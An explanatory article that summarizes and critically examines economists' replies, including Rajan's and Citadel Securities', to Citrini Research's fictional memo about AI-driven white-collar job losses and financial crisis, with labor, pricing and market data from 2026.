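# Economists' Rebuttals to the Citrini Research White-Collar Collapse Scenario

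## The Citrini memo and the market reaction that drew economists' replies

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a fictional investment memo in which artificial intelligence (AI) sets off a recession and financial crisis in the United States. It appeared on Substack on 22 February 2026 under the headline "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". In the story, AI replaces large numbers of white-collar workers, who then cut their spending. The companies that used to sell to them automate further to save money, and the losses reach lenders. US stocks fell the day after the memo appeared. Over the following weeks, a number of economists published arguments that the scenario was wrong, or at least too gloomy.

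James van Geelen, a former Los Angeles paramedic with degrees in biology and psychology, founded Citrini, which has published market research since 2023 and had more than 119,000 subscribers when the memo came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune, in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, that van Geelen had been warning about white-collar jobs since at least April 2025. Alap Shah, whom Citrini credits as co-author, came up with the idea for the memo and wrote two companion pieces, while Citrini wrote the memo itself. Shah runs Lotus Technology Management, a long-short equity fund according to the Hidden Forces podcast page *Why History Can't Prepare Us for What Comes Next*. Such a fund buys shares it expects to rise and bets against those it expects to fall. Shah told Bloomberg TV on 24 February that Lotus had bet against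 businesses it thought AI would disrupt and owned semiconductor shares it thought would gain. He therefore stood to profit from the kind of selloff that followed, though he said its size surprised him.

Shah's own forecast was milder than the memo's fictional scenario. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that he sketched a loss of 5% of white-collar jobs within 18 months and wanted a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion it. White-collar workers make up half of US employment by the memo's count, so a 5% cut would add roughly two and a half points to the unemployment rate if none of them found other work, compared with a rise of about six points in the memo.

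The memo is written as a retrospective dated 30 June 2028, in which a narrator explains to clients how things went wrong. The account includes invented news headlines about real companies. In the preface Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it is meant to prepare readers for "left tail risks", investors' term for unlikely and very bad outcomes. The closing lines return to February 2026, where Citrini says it is certain that some of these events will not happen and equally certain that machine intelligence will keep improving. Citrini never calls the scenario as a whole probable or assigns it a probability, so critics contradict the memo if they show that one step would not lead to the next, but not if they show only that the scenario is unlikely.

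### The chain of events

The scenario begins in software. In late 2025, coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision, become good enough for one competent developer to reproduce the core of a mid-sized business application in weeks. Few customers need to build a replacement, because being able to do so lets them negotiate lower prices. In one anecdote, a salesperson expects to raise the price by 5% and ends up renewing the contract at a 30% discount. Software firms also sell a license for each user, so a client that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licenses. The software firms then cut their own staff and spend the savings on AI, the technology that is hurting their business. Each firm's choice makes sense for that firm, but together these choices lead to more layoffs.

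In the memo's scenario, by early 2027 AI agents run in the background on people's phones and look for better prices all day without being asked. They compare five platforms even for a box of protein bars, which people don't bother to do. This removes what Citrini calls "friction", the haste, habit and boredom that lead people to accept a bad price. Subscriptions that renew unnoticed lose their value, as does the inertia of insurance customers, which in the memo is worth 15–20% of premiums. The commission of a home buyer's agent drops from 2.5–3% to under 1% in big cities. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, can no longer rely on customer loyalty because agents don't choose an app out of habit. Agents also avoid the 2–3% fee on card purchases by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value in dollars, which hurts Mastercard and, most of all, American Express.

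In the memo's scenario, the trouble spreads beyond a few industries because every company with office staff is tempted to replace some of them with AI. Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total bill has dropped from $105 million to $90 million. The AI boom therefore survives the recession, because firms short of revenue buy more AI to save money. An ordinary downturn tends to end as builders stop building, interest rates fall and building resumes. In the memo, better AI leads to layoffs, layoffs weaken spending, weak spending squeezes profit margins, and firms respond by buying more AI. Citrini calls this loop the "intelligence displacement spiral" and says it has "no natural brake". New occupations don't stop it, because AI keeps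 improving at the tasks people would move to.

The professionals who lose their jobs move into lower-paid work. A product manager at Salesforce who earned $180,000 looks for work for six months, then starts driving for Uber and makes $45,000. When enough people do the same, existing drivers and service workers face more competition, and their pay falls too. Then self-driving vehicles begin to replace the drivers.

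In the memo, the trouble then spreads to finance. Software companies that investors bought with private credit (loans from investment funds rather than from banks or public bond markets) start to default. Lenders then begin to doubt the $13 trillion of home mortgages, although a full mortgage crisis is still only a fear in June 2028. Meanwhile, federal receipts, which come largely from taxes on pay, fall to 12% below the official baseline just as more households need support.

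In the memo's scenario, unemployment has just reached 10.2% when the narrator writes. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen 38% from a peak near 8,000 in October 2026, which would leave it at about 5,000. Workers' share of national income has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. The actual unemployment rate when the memo came out was 4.28%, according to *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities.

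### Where the money goes

A small example shows why much of the argument depends on that last number. In an economy that produces $1,000 of goods a week, workers might receive $560 as wages and owners $440 as profit. The workers' 56% is the labor share. For all the goods to sell, households, firms that buy equipment, the government and foreign customers must together spend $1,000 on them. Economists call this total spending aggregate demand.

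Now automation moves $100 a week from wages to profits, and the labor share falls to the memo's 46%. The effect on spending depends on the marginal propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Suppose it is 90 cents for workers and 40 cents for owners. Workers then spend $90 less and owners $40 more, so household spending falls by $50. If the owners invest that $50 in new data centers, or the government taxes it and spends it, aggregate demand is still $1,000 and production need not fall. If nobody spends it, firms sell less, cut output and staff, and start the following week at a lower level of output.

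In the bad version, Citrini uses "ghost GDP" to mean output that the national accounts record but that never circulates through households. The narrator supports the idea with a joke that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods (the restaurant meals, holidays and renovations that people can put off). But the machines have owners, who receive income. Flight points out that people who live on profits spend less of each extra dollar than people who live on wages, but still spend some of it. Citrini's sample company cuts its payroll by $30 million and raises its AI spending by $15 million. The other $15 million must go to shareholders or, through lower prices, to customers, and the memo does not estimate how much of it they would spend.

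Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by something like 3–4%, because the layoffs hit high earners. It grants that poorer households spend more of each extra dollar they receive, but the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, so each job lost at the top removes more spending.

The memo's own numbers allow a rough check of its 3–4% estimate. In the memo, white-collar workers drive about 75% of discretionary spending. If 2% of them, with average habits, stopped such spending altogether, the total would fall by 1.5%. For it to fall by 3–4%, the people who lose their jobs must spend much more than their colleagues, or the colleagues who keep their jobs must save more out of fear. The memo includes both effects. If fear alone accounted for the rest of the drop, white-collar workers who kept their jobs would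 have to cut discretionary spending by roughly 2 to 3.5%, and at least half of the total drop would come from people whose salaries had not changed. That is possible, since recessions do frighten people into saving, but the estimate would then depend as much on how worried people are as on how many jobs AI takes.

### The market on 23 February

On Monday, traders' first chance to react, the S&P 500 fell 1% to 6,837.75, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite fell 1.1%, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Several companies that Citrini had named fell much further. Towfighi, in *Dow tumbles more than 800 points*, reported for CNN that American Express lost 7.2%, its worst day since April, while DoorDash lost 6.6% and the private-equity firm KKR lost 8.9%. A fund that tracks software stocks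 dropped 4.8%, according to the Taipei Times, and ended about 35% below its peak of the previous September, extending a slide that had begun five months before the memo.

Other news was also affecting stocks. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's sweeping import tariffs; he announced a new 10% tariff the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. On Monday the AI company Anthropic published a blog post about using its Claude Code tool to modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM machines. IBM, which does not appear in the memo, fell 13.2%. A Reuters story, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (Thomas, 2026), tied the fall to that post. Another new Anthropic tool, which looks for security flaws in software, was hurting cybersecurity firms, and CrowdStrike lost 9.8%. Airlines fell because of a snowstorm.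 An Associated Press market report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), covered the tariffs, the cybersecurity losses and the airlines without mentioning Citrini.

The 1% fall in the index is therefore poor evidence of the memo's influence. The falls in American Express and DoorDash are better evidence, since Citrini had singled out both companies the day before and CNN reported no other news about either. KKR's fall is harder to attribute to the memo, because investors had already been selling shares in firms with loans to software companies for weeks. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was about right to suggest that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

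In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, economics writer Noah Smith doubted that traders had learned anything from the memo. He argued that Anthropic's announcements were news about what a model could do, whereas the memo was only a story, and that analysts who cover Visa and Mastercard had surely thought about AI before a blogger brought it up. He attributed the falls in share prices to a wave of sentiment, in which traders sold shares in companies they had just read about. He thought DoorDash illustrated this, since programmers could have copied its app long before AI. Its early start and its network of restaurants, drivers and customers protect the company, and a coding agent cannot create those.

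The rebound fits his reading but does not prove it. On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8% and recovered nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/24/2026* (2026). The chipmaker AMD helped lead the gains after it announced a large AI deal with Meta. Much of the bad news had also been about AI.

### Two claims in one memo

Smith also separated the memo's microeconomic claim, about which firms and jobs AI will disrupt, from its macroeconomic claim, about how that disruption will affect the economy as a whole. Most of the later argument can be sorted by the same distinction. Smith took no position on the microeconomic claim because he lacked expertise in the industries concerned. He criticized the macroeconomic claim because Citrini uses no explicit model, so readers have to guess which assumption makes the economy crash.

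On Thursday 26 February, in the same week, the payments company Block announced that it was cutting 40% of its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote to shareholders that "intelligence tools" had changed what it means to run a company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The week the AI scare turned real*, reported that the shares rose nearly 14% the next day. The memo's scenario begins with layoffs that lift share prices, so Block is evidence for the first claim, though only from one company. It provides no evidence either way on the second, because whether national spending falls depends on what Block's former employees, shareholders and customers do next.

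The second claim depends partly on the first, because the displacement spiral would be weaker if AI replaced workers slowly. But an objection to the second claim does not weaken the first, since total spending could hold up while a great many professionals lose their careers. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, addressed the second claim separately in his reply on the blog Marginal Revolution (2026). He supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI would change the world faster than he thinks plausible, and still denied that spending would run short.

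The main responses came quickly:

- 23 February: John Loeber, in a post on X that Noahpinion recommended, disputed the claim about white-collar jobs. Albert Edwards, a strategist at Société Générale, took Citrini's side and wrote that the doomsday scenario had already arrived.
- 23–24 February: Tyler Cowen, on aggregate demand.
- 24 February: Noah Smith, on the macroeconomic claim, and Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, on both.
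- 26 February: Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, for the newsletter Economic Forces.
- 27 February: Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, who compared the selloff to a bank run that starts from an unfounded rumor.
- 12 March: Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, in a column, Rajan (2026), that also ran as Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*
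- In the same weeks: the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman, in his newsletter, with Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, on whether the collapse of an industry brings on a financial crisis.

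## Raghuram Rajan: slow adoption, and a worse outcome if a few firms control AI

Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, thought Citrini had exaggerated how fast AI would replace office workers. He also saw a worse possibility, in which a few companies control AI and keep most of the gains. Rajan was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund from 2003 to 2006 and later led India's central bank, according to his Chicago Booth faculty profile. Project Syndicate published his reply around 10 March 2026, and the copy dated 12 March is a reprint. Akhil Rajan, a law student at Yale, contributed to the column.

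News coverage tended to lead with the reassuring part of Rajan's argument. A wire report in Free Press Journal (2026) opened with his view that fears for white-collar jobs may be overstated, and its summary mentioned concentrated corporate gains only as one end of a range of outcomes.

### Why Rajan expects slow change

First, Rajan expects adoption frictions to hold AI back outside software and a few other sectors. These frictions are the costs, rules, habits and reorganization that delay the use of a technology that already works. In a second column that May, *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, Rajan (2026) wrote that most large businesses were experimenting intensely but had yet to hand a whole process to AI. Many still had to put their old records in order before an AI system could learn from them. They also worried about data leaks and about errors that could ruin a brand.

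He adds that customers pay for reliable service as well as for the technology behind it. An established insurer has people and procedures for handling a claim that goes wrong, and a start-up with better software may not, so the insurer can survive for a while with worse tools. Even if the insurer fails, cheaper production may create work for people as well as for more AI. Rajan's only example is influencers, whose work arose with the internet.

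He had made part of this case in late February, in a Bloomberg Television interview reported by Business Today. Citrini had warned of falling revenue at India's software exporters, and Indian technology shares had dropped that week. Rajan advised people not to get "overly wound up" over science fiction. He said the people who create a technology adopt it fastest and don't see how much longer everyone else takes. He expected India's services exports to hold up in many areas outside software. Multinationals were still moving complex work to their Indian offices, where a consultant costs about a fifth as much as a comparable one in the West and can use the same AI tools. But he also said that Indian firms and their staff would have to "retool really fast", which is hard to reconcile with a gradual transition.

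In the March column, which Chicago Booth also published, Rajan describes the memo as a scenario in which AI "ends most white-collar employment by 2028". The memo's scenario is milder, with unemployment rising by about six percentage points, to 10.2%, and white-collar workers holding half of all jobs. If every additional unemployed person came from an office job, about 12% of white-collar workers would be out of work. Others in the memo have lost an office job and taken a worse one, like the product manager who drives for Uber, but Citrini doesn't say how many. Rajan's description would be right only if more than half of white-collar workers lost their positions and about three-quarters of those people found other work by June 2028.

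The gap between "most" and 12% makes his argument less reassuring. Habit and bureaucracy will probably keep most office workers in their jobs until 2028, but they are less likely to protect seven out of every eight.

### How telephone operators lost their jobs

As evidence, Rajan writes that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but that the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s.

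The technology is older than that. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces it to an automatic switch that Almon Strowger invented in 1889. AT&T, which ran most US telephones through its Bell companies, installed its first dial sets in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California. Rajan's date in the 1980s must refer to an independent telephone company, or to operators who did something other than connect local calls. Either way, the change took about 90 years after the switch was invented, which is even slower than he suggests.

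AT&T waited because automatic switches were at first no better or cheaper than human operators. Its early trials, soon after 1900, produced no real savings, and the switches took another decade of work to match operators for speed and accuracy.

The second obstacle was that operators did far more than plug in wires. They helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone, timed calls and wrote the tickets used for billing. AT&T had built its telephone sets, directories and prices around them. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had only digits, so AT&T added letters to let callers dial the start of the exchange's name. The switch itself took a few minutes, but an exchange typically needed two or three years of preparation, including new equipment, new directories and regulators' approval.

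After 1919, AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching mainly because many towns were small. The number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers. An exchange area with 500 subscribers has about 125,000 possible pairs of callers, and one with 45,000 has more than a billion. In a large city, operators had to pass calls from one switchboard to another, and each new subscriber made connecting calls harder. A few operators could handle the calls in a small town, so a machine saved little. AT&T automated the big cities first and reached smaller places as the equipment improved or the towns grew. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed the work, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider those interruptions too short to explain a delay of decades.

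This supports Rajan on one important point, that a narrow task can be hard to automate when many other tasks depend on it, as in a lot of office work.

But most city operators' work had gone before the Second World War, decades before the last operator left Santa Catalina in 1978. Dial service reached 32% of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Half the network had switched within about twenty years of the Norfolk installation, and the rest took almost forty more.

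The change was sudden within a single town. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The timing of the switch could be nearly random. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939.

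National totals hide much of this because the telephone network was growing so fast. The industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, even though a third of Bell telephones switched to dial service between 1920 and 1930. AT&T had mostly hired young, white, American-born women. Census figures imply that their operator jobs fell by three-fifths, from about 108,000 in 1930 to 42,000 in 1940, 38 years before AT&T finished switching to dial. Some of that fall probably reflects the Depression and longer schooling. The number of other operators rose over the same decade, since the remaining work, such as long-distance and emergency calls, required experience.

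Feigenbaum and Gross also followed the women who lost their jobs. Most women changed their surname when they married, which usually makes them hard to find in the next census, so they used family trees that genealogists had posted online. They compared operators in cities that automated with similar working women from the same neighborhoods, and with operators in cities that had not automated. Operators who were over 25 at the first census were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later if their city had automated. Among women of all ages who still worked, automation raised the chance of moving into a lower-paid occupation by about 10 percentage points. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and 33 had found work in other industries, leaving about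 a third with neither.

Younger women, who entered the job market after the operators' jobs had gone, did better. Their employment rate did not measurably fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses, though the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a small loss. But in cities where the Depression had left spending weak, the lost jobs seem to have outweighed the new ones. This weakens the telephone operator example as a rebuttal to Citrini, because in the memo spending is weak everywhere.

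The comparison with AI has other limits. Operators were about 2% of working women in 1920, while Citrini's scenario concerns half of the workforce. AI needs no new wires in each town, and a company can subscribe to a model in an afternoon, although it still has to rearrange work around the model. AT&T was a regulated monopoly with few rivals pressing it to move faster, whereas Rajan himself expects younger companies that use AI to put pressure on older ones.

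By a rough calculation, the telephone example supports a delay of about two years. Between 1919 and 1940, dial service spread to about another 3% of Bell telephones each year. In the memo, about 12% of white-collar workers end up unemployed within 28 months, or around 5% a year. At the telephone's pace, that would take four years, moving the crisis from 2028 to 2030. The comparison is imperfect because telephones are not jobs, and the 1920s show that an industry can automate and hire at the same time. Still, the example is a better argument against Citrini's dates than against the scenario. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities relied on surveys of how much people use AI at work, which test the speed of adoption more directly.

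### Two futures for the same savings

But Rajan also writes that "in some ways, Citrini's scenario is not pessimistic enough." He argues that the outcome depends on how good AI becomes and how soon, how quickly firms adopt it, who profits, and how society reacts. He describes two futures that differ mainly in who profits.

In Rajan's first scenario, a few platforms pull far ahead of their competitors. He gives Anthropic and Meta as examples. They charge high prices year after year, and other companies pay because AI lets them dismiss office staff. The platforms employ few people, so the money goes to those few and to shareholders. The dismissed workers find too few similar jobs, so they compete for work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which pushes down wages in those jobs. Plumbers, masons and machinists are safe for longer, until former office workers retrain and robots improve.

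The part about workers closely follows the memo, but Rajan adds an argument about the price of AI. In his second future, no company dominates AI because "ChatGPT 33.2, Gemini 25, and all the others" are so similar. AI is then cheap, and the companies that use it keep more of what they save. They can lower their prices, sell more and hire people for other work. He warns that this future could still be "devastating for white-collar jobs", but expects much less pain overall because people's savings would buy more.

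Suppose an insurer pays $30 million a year to claims staff whose work AI can do, and the computing costs the AI provider $1 million. If only a couple of platforms can do the work, they might charge $26 million. The insurer accepts because it still saves $4 million by dismissing its staff. The platform makes $25 million in profit, and policyholders gain at most $4 million. If a dozen providers can do the work, they will undercut each other until the price is close to cost, say $2 million. The insurer then saves $28 million. Rival insurers save as much, so they lower premiums to compete for customers, and most of the $28 million goes to policyholders, who can spend it on something else.

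The claims staff lose $30 million in wages in both cases. Competition among AI providers changes who receives that money but saves none of the original jobs, and it might speed up the layoffs. If reorganizing the claims department costs the equivalent of $5 million a year, the insurer has no financial reason to do it for a saving of $4 million, but it does for a saving of $28 million. Rajan doesn't discuss this possibility. His second future also depends on competition among the companies that use AI, because an insurer with no serious rivals could keep the $28 million for its shareholders.

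Citrini's own sample company falls between the two futures, since half of what it saves on wages goes to its AI provider.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought such a split could not last. In his reply to the memo, he argued that $70 of AI might replace $100 of labor for a month or two before competition brought the price down to $7 and then to 70 cents. If AI is good enough to replace professionals and cheap enough for everyone to leave agents running all day, as in the memo, it can't also cost companies most of what they save on labor. He added that an agent able to find the cheapest meal delivery can also find a cheaper agent, so an AI company that tried to take a commission on every purchase would lose its customers the way DoorDash does in the memo.

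If he is right, Rajan's first future is unlikely, and so are Citrini's large AI budgets, unless companies use vastly more AI. But a price that low would also weaken Rajan's point about India. An Indian consultant who costs a fifth as much as a Western one would still be cheaper than a Western consultant with the same software, but would charge about $20 for $100 worth of work that software could do alone for $7.

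Mowshowitz identified a weak point in his own argument. On Citrini's timetable, he wrote, there would not be enough computing power for everything the memo describes, so computing power would become much more expensive. Competition can push prices down to cost but not below it for long, and prices can stay well above cost when every provider is short of chips. Rajan made a similar point in May, citing projections that the United States would run short of computing power in the following year. He expected customers to put off reorganizing around AI if they couldn't count on a supply at a reasonable price. A shortage would therefore keep AI expensive, as in his first future, but it would also slow the layoffs.

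### What happened to AI prices in 2026

Rajan wrote in March that current trends made the competitive future the likelier one. By October prices had moved strongly in his direction. AI companies charge business users by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, with one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher price for the text it writes (output). A dated list of price changes from Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, includes these:

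| Model | Date in 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| The same model after a price cut | 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2.00 | $10.00 |
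| Anthropic Fable 5 | June | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Anthropic Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10.00 | $50.00 |

In three months the price of OpenAI's small Luna model fell by about 90%, matching Mowshowitz's drop from $70 to $7. The cuts look like a response to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models on 22 September. Woolf also points to pressure from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A chart OpenAI published with its July cut compared models by quality and cost per task, and at the old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Open-weight models matter for Rajan's argument because many companies can offer the same one, so no single seller controls its price.

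Anthropic's largest model, Fable 5.1, has the same basic prices as Fable 5, but Anthropic cut the charge for rereading the earlier part of a conversation by 75%. A coding agent rereads that text at every step, and Woolf says this charge makes up 96% to 99% of the token cost of running one. He estimates that the cut made using the model for coding 70% to 75% cheaper.

Customers did not necessarily spend less on AI, though. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many different models. The average cost of a token fell to 43% of its April level, while total spending rose. Vercel's customers must therefore have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens as in April. In June, 财新网's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Caixin, described large companies and start-ups that were unhappy about fast-rising AI costs and were turning to cheaper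 models, some of them Chinese. Rajan's competitive future requires companies to be "spared from expending enormous sums on AI". Cheaper tokens help with that only if companies don't buy so many more that their total spending still rises.

Low prices in 2026 also don't guarantee low prices later. The Chinese technology newsletter 降噪NoNoise (2026), in *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了* ("The price war over large models has reached Silicon Valley"), argued in July that AI companies were cutting prices to win corporate customers before those customers settled on a supplier. Once a company has built a model into its daily work, switching to another is expensive. The newsletter expected the price war to reduce profit margins until only a few well-funded companies remained. Those companies could then raise prices, moving the industry from Rajan's second future to his first.

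Woolf sees little to stop customers from leaving. He writes that a programmer can try another model by changing one setting, and that many competitors offer a good enough substitute. His argument is convincing for programmers, but less so for an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around one company's model, tested it for errors and trained its staff to check the results. Rajan's two arguments are in tension here, because the connected tasks that make a company slow to adopt AI would also make it slow to change suppliers, as AT&T was slow to leave a system built around operators. Open-weight models reduce the problem because customers can move them to another host.

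Price lists also can't show whether the sellers make money. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go public, and Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) noted that they needed to convince investors that their businesses were sustainable. A company that sells below cost to gain customers will eventually have to raise prices or find cheaper ways to run its models. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, one of its September models, needs less computing than the previous version, which suggests that at least some of the price cuts can last.

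Rajan had doubted in May that any company would escape this competition. He wrote that no model had yet gained a lasting advantage. Even if one lab built a model that could improve itself, others could catch up, for instance by hiring people who knew how it worked. The ways out he saw for the labs were to appeal to different groups of customers, merge or collude. The price cuts of the following months fit that view well. They are good evidence that no platform dominated in 2026, but only weak evidence about a market where companies have spent years building their work around a particular model.

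### What governments could do, and what gets in the way

Rajan thinks governments could help bring about the competitive future. They could regulate AI prices or refuse to protect AI companies from competitors that copy their models. Refusing protection would make it hard to charge a high price for long, though it would also reduce the reward for building a better model. He expects the AI companies to lobby hard against such rules and to warn, "not entirely incorrectly" in his words, that clumsy regulation would slow innovation and help rival countries. He thinks the pressure to act will remain strong anyway if enough people are suffering.

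If prices stay high, a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. Rajan argues that this would be hard in practice because someone would have to decide which profits come from AI and are larger than normal, and a company like Google earns money from advertising, cloud computing and AI. The windfall tax that Alap Shah proposed would face the same problem.

Identifying the people who should receive the money is just as hard. Suppose a law firm buys an AI system, loses its biggest client and dismisses a paralegal who was not very good at the job. Officials running a program for workers displaced by AI would have to decide whether the dismissal was due to the AI system, the lost client or the paralegal's performance. Rajan notes that governments have already found it hard to help workers hurt by foreign trade.

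One way around this is to pay generous benefits to everyone who is out of work, whatever the reason. Rajan expects demands for this and sees it as a first step toward a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. But many jobs would still need people, and higher benefits raise the wage at which people will take them. If a job pays $700 a week and the unemployed receive $300, taking the job is worth an extra $400. If benefits rise to $600, it is worth only $100, and many people will wait for a better offer. Employers then have to pay more, so they create fewer jobs, and AI becomes cheaper than workers for more tasks. Rajan therefore finds unemployment that is "large scale but not universal" awkward. Nobody would need an incentive to take a job if machines did all the work, but in his scenarios some people must keep working while many others can't find work. He has no full answer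 to this, but he suggests a somewhat better safety net, encouragement for companies to create jobs, and retraining where possible.

Rajan hopes AI will roll out slowly enough for workers to learn to use it before it replaces them, in an industry competitive enough to spread the gains. In the May column, he found some reasons to expect a slower rollout. Companies might hesitate to dismiss staff outside a recession for fear of a political backlash, and local governments were beginning to block new data centers. Several Indiana counties had already declared a moratorium on building them. Fear of a backlash would weaken the early part of the memo's displacement spiral, in which companies start to cut jobs while the economy is still healthy, but it would offer no protection once a recession had begun.

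The last problem in Rajan's March column is debt. AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily to build data centers, and the loans make sense only if large profits follow. If one platform did come close to a monopoly, Rajan is almost certain that governments would regulate or tax away much of its profit. He asks how the company would then repay its lenders and whether a financial crisis would follow. By May he was worried about the same debts for the opposite reason, because competition might prevent those profits from appearing. A price war like the one in 2026 helps the companies that buy AI and their customers, but it makes the data center loans harder to repay.

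## Citadel Securities: adoption data and the cost of computing

While Rajan drew on the history of the telephone, Frank Flight searched current data for signs that AI was replacing workers and found few. Citadel Securities (2026) published his reply on 24 February, two days after the memo. He argued that companies were adopting AI more slowly than Citrini's scenario requires, and that the cost of computing would limit how much work they could automate.

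Citadel Securities is a trading firm that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, described as Ken Griffin's market-making giant. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same securities all day and earns the small difference between the two prices. Flight writes about the economy for the firm's professional clients, and his note carries a disclaimer that it "does not constitute investment research". On 17 February, before Citrini published its scenario, Flight (2026) told clients in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that investors worried too much about AI and jobs and too little about inflation. But his two main data series come from outside the firm, and anyone can check them.

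### Job advertisements for software engineers

Flight first cites an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over a year. Software is a sensible place to look because the collapse described in the memo begins there. The figure comes from a weekly index by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Indeed collects advertisements from its own site and employers' websites, removes duplicates and sorts them by job title. It then takes a seven-day average of the count, adjusts it for the season and expresses it relative to a baseline of 100, the level on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic.

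On the day of Flight's note the software index stood at 70.9, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a page in FRED, the data library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Employers were advertising 29% fewer software jobs than before the pandemic. A rise of 11% implies an index of about 64 a year earlier, so the recovery had made up only about a fifth of the loss. The choice of starting date also makes the rise look larger. On 7 February 2025 the index was at 66.0 and falling by more than a tenth of a point a day. Measured from that level, the rise is 7%.

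Even a 7% rise stands out, because postings for all occupations fell 5.9% in the year to 23 January 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The low level of software postings does not prove that AI took the missing jobs, because postings in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

The larger problem is that job postings don't measure employment. Indeed Hiring Lab warns that one posting can stand for several openings, that some stay online after the job is filled, and that employers in high-turnover fields advertise more. If a company dismisses 50 junior programmers and advertises for five senior ones, postings rise by five while employment falls by at least 45.

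Something like this may be happening to young programmers. Guillermo Gallacher, writing for Indeed Hiring Lab in July 2026, found that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title, many of them also senior, accounted for 37%. In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) contrasted the recovery in listings with a 20% fall in employment among young developers.

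By Gallacher's figures, the index stood at 72.5 in June 2026, still 27.5% below its pre-pandemic level. That was almost 15% higher than in late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, but only about 2% higher than when Flight wrote his note roughly four months earlier. Using counts of openings at more than 9,000 technology companies around the world, Rachitsky (2026) reported in *State of the tech job market* in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Hiring elsewhere had picked up by then. US employers had 7.7 million openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026).

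Gallacher gives Flight some support beyond software. Job postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI between May 2022 and May 2026, but between May 2025 and May 2026 those occupations generally recovered most. He cautions that the correlation doesn't show that AI caused the recovery.

The postings still support the narrow claim that coding agents had not destroyed demand for experienced programmers by mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence against the memo. In its scenario, share prices keep rising until October 2026 and most of the damage comes later, so healthy postings in February 2026 fit both Flight's view and Citrini's.

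### How many people use AI at work

Flight's second series is the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run online every quarter with a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. The first round on AI, in August 2024, had more than 5,000 respondents. People with jobs answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and those who say yes also report how often they use it.

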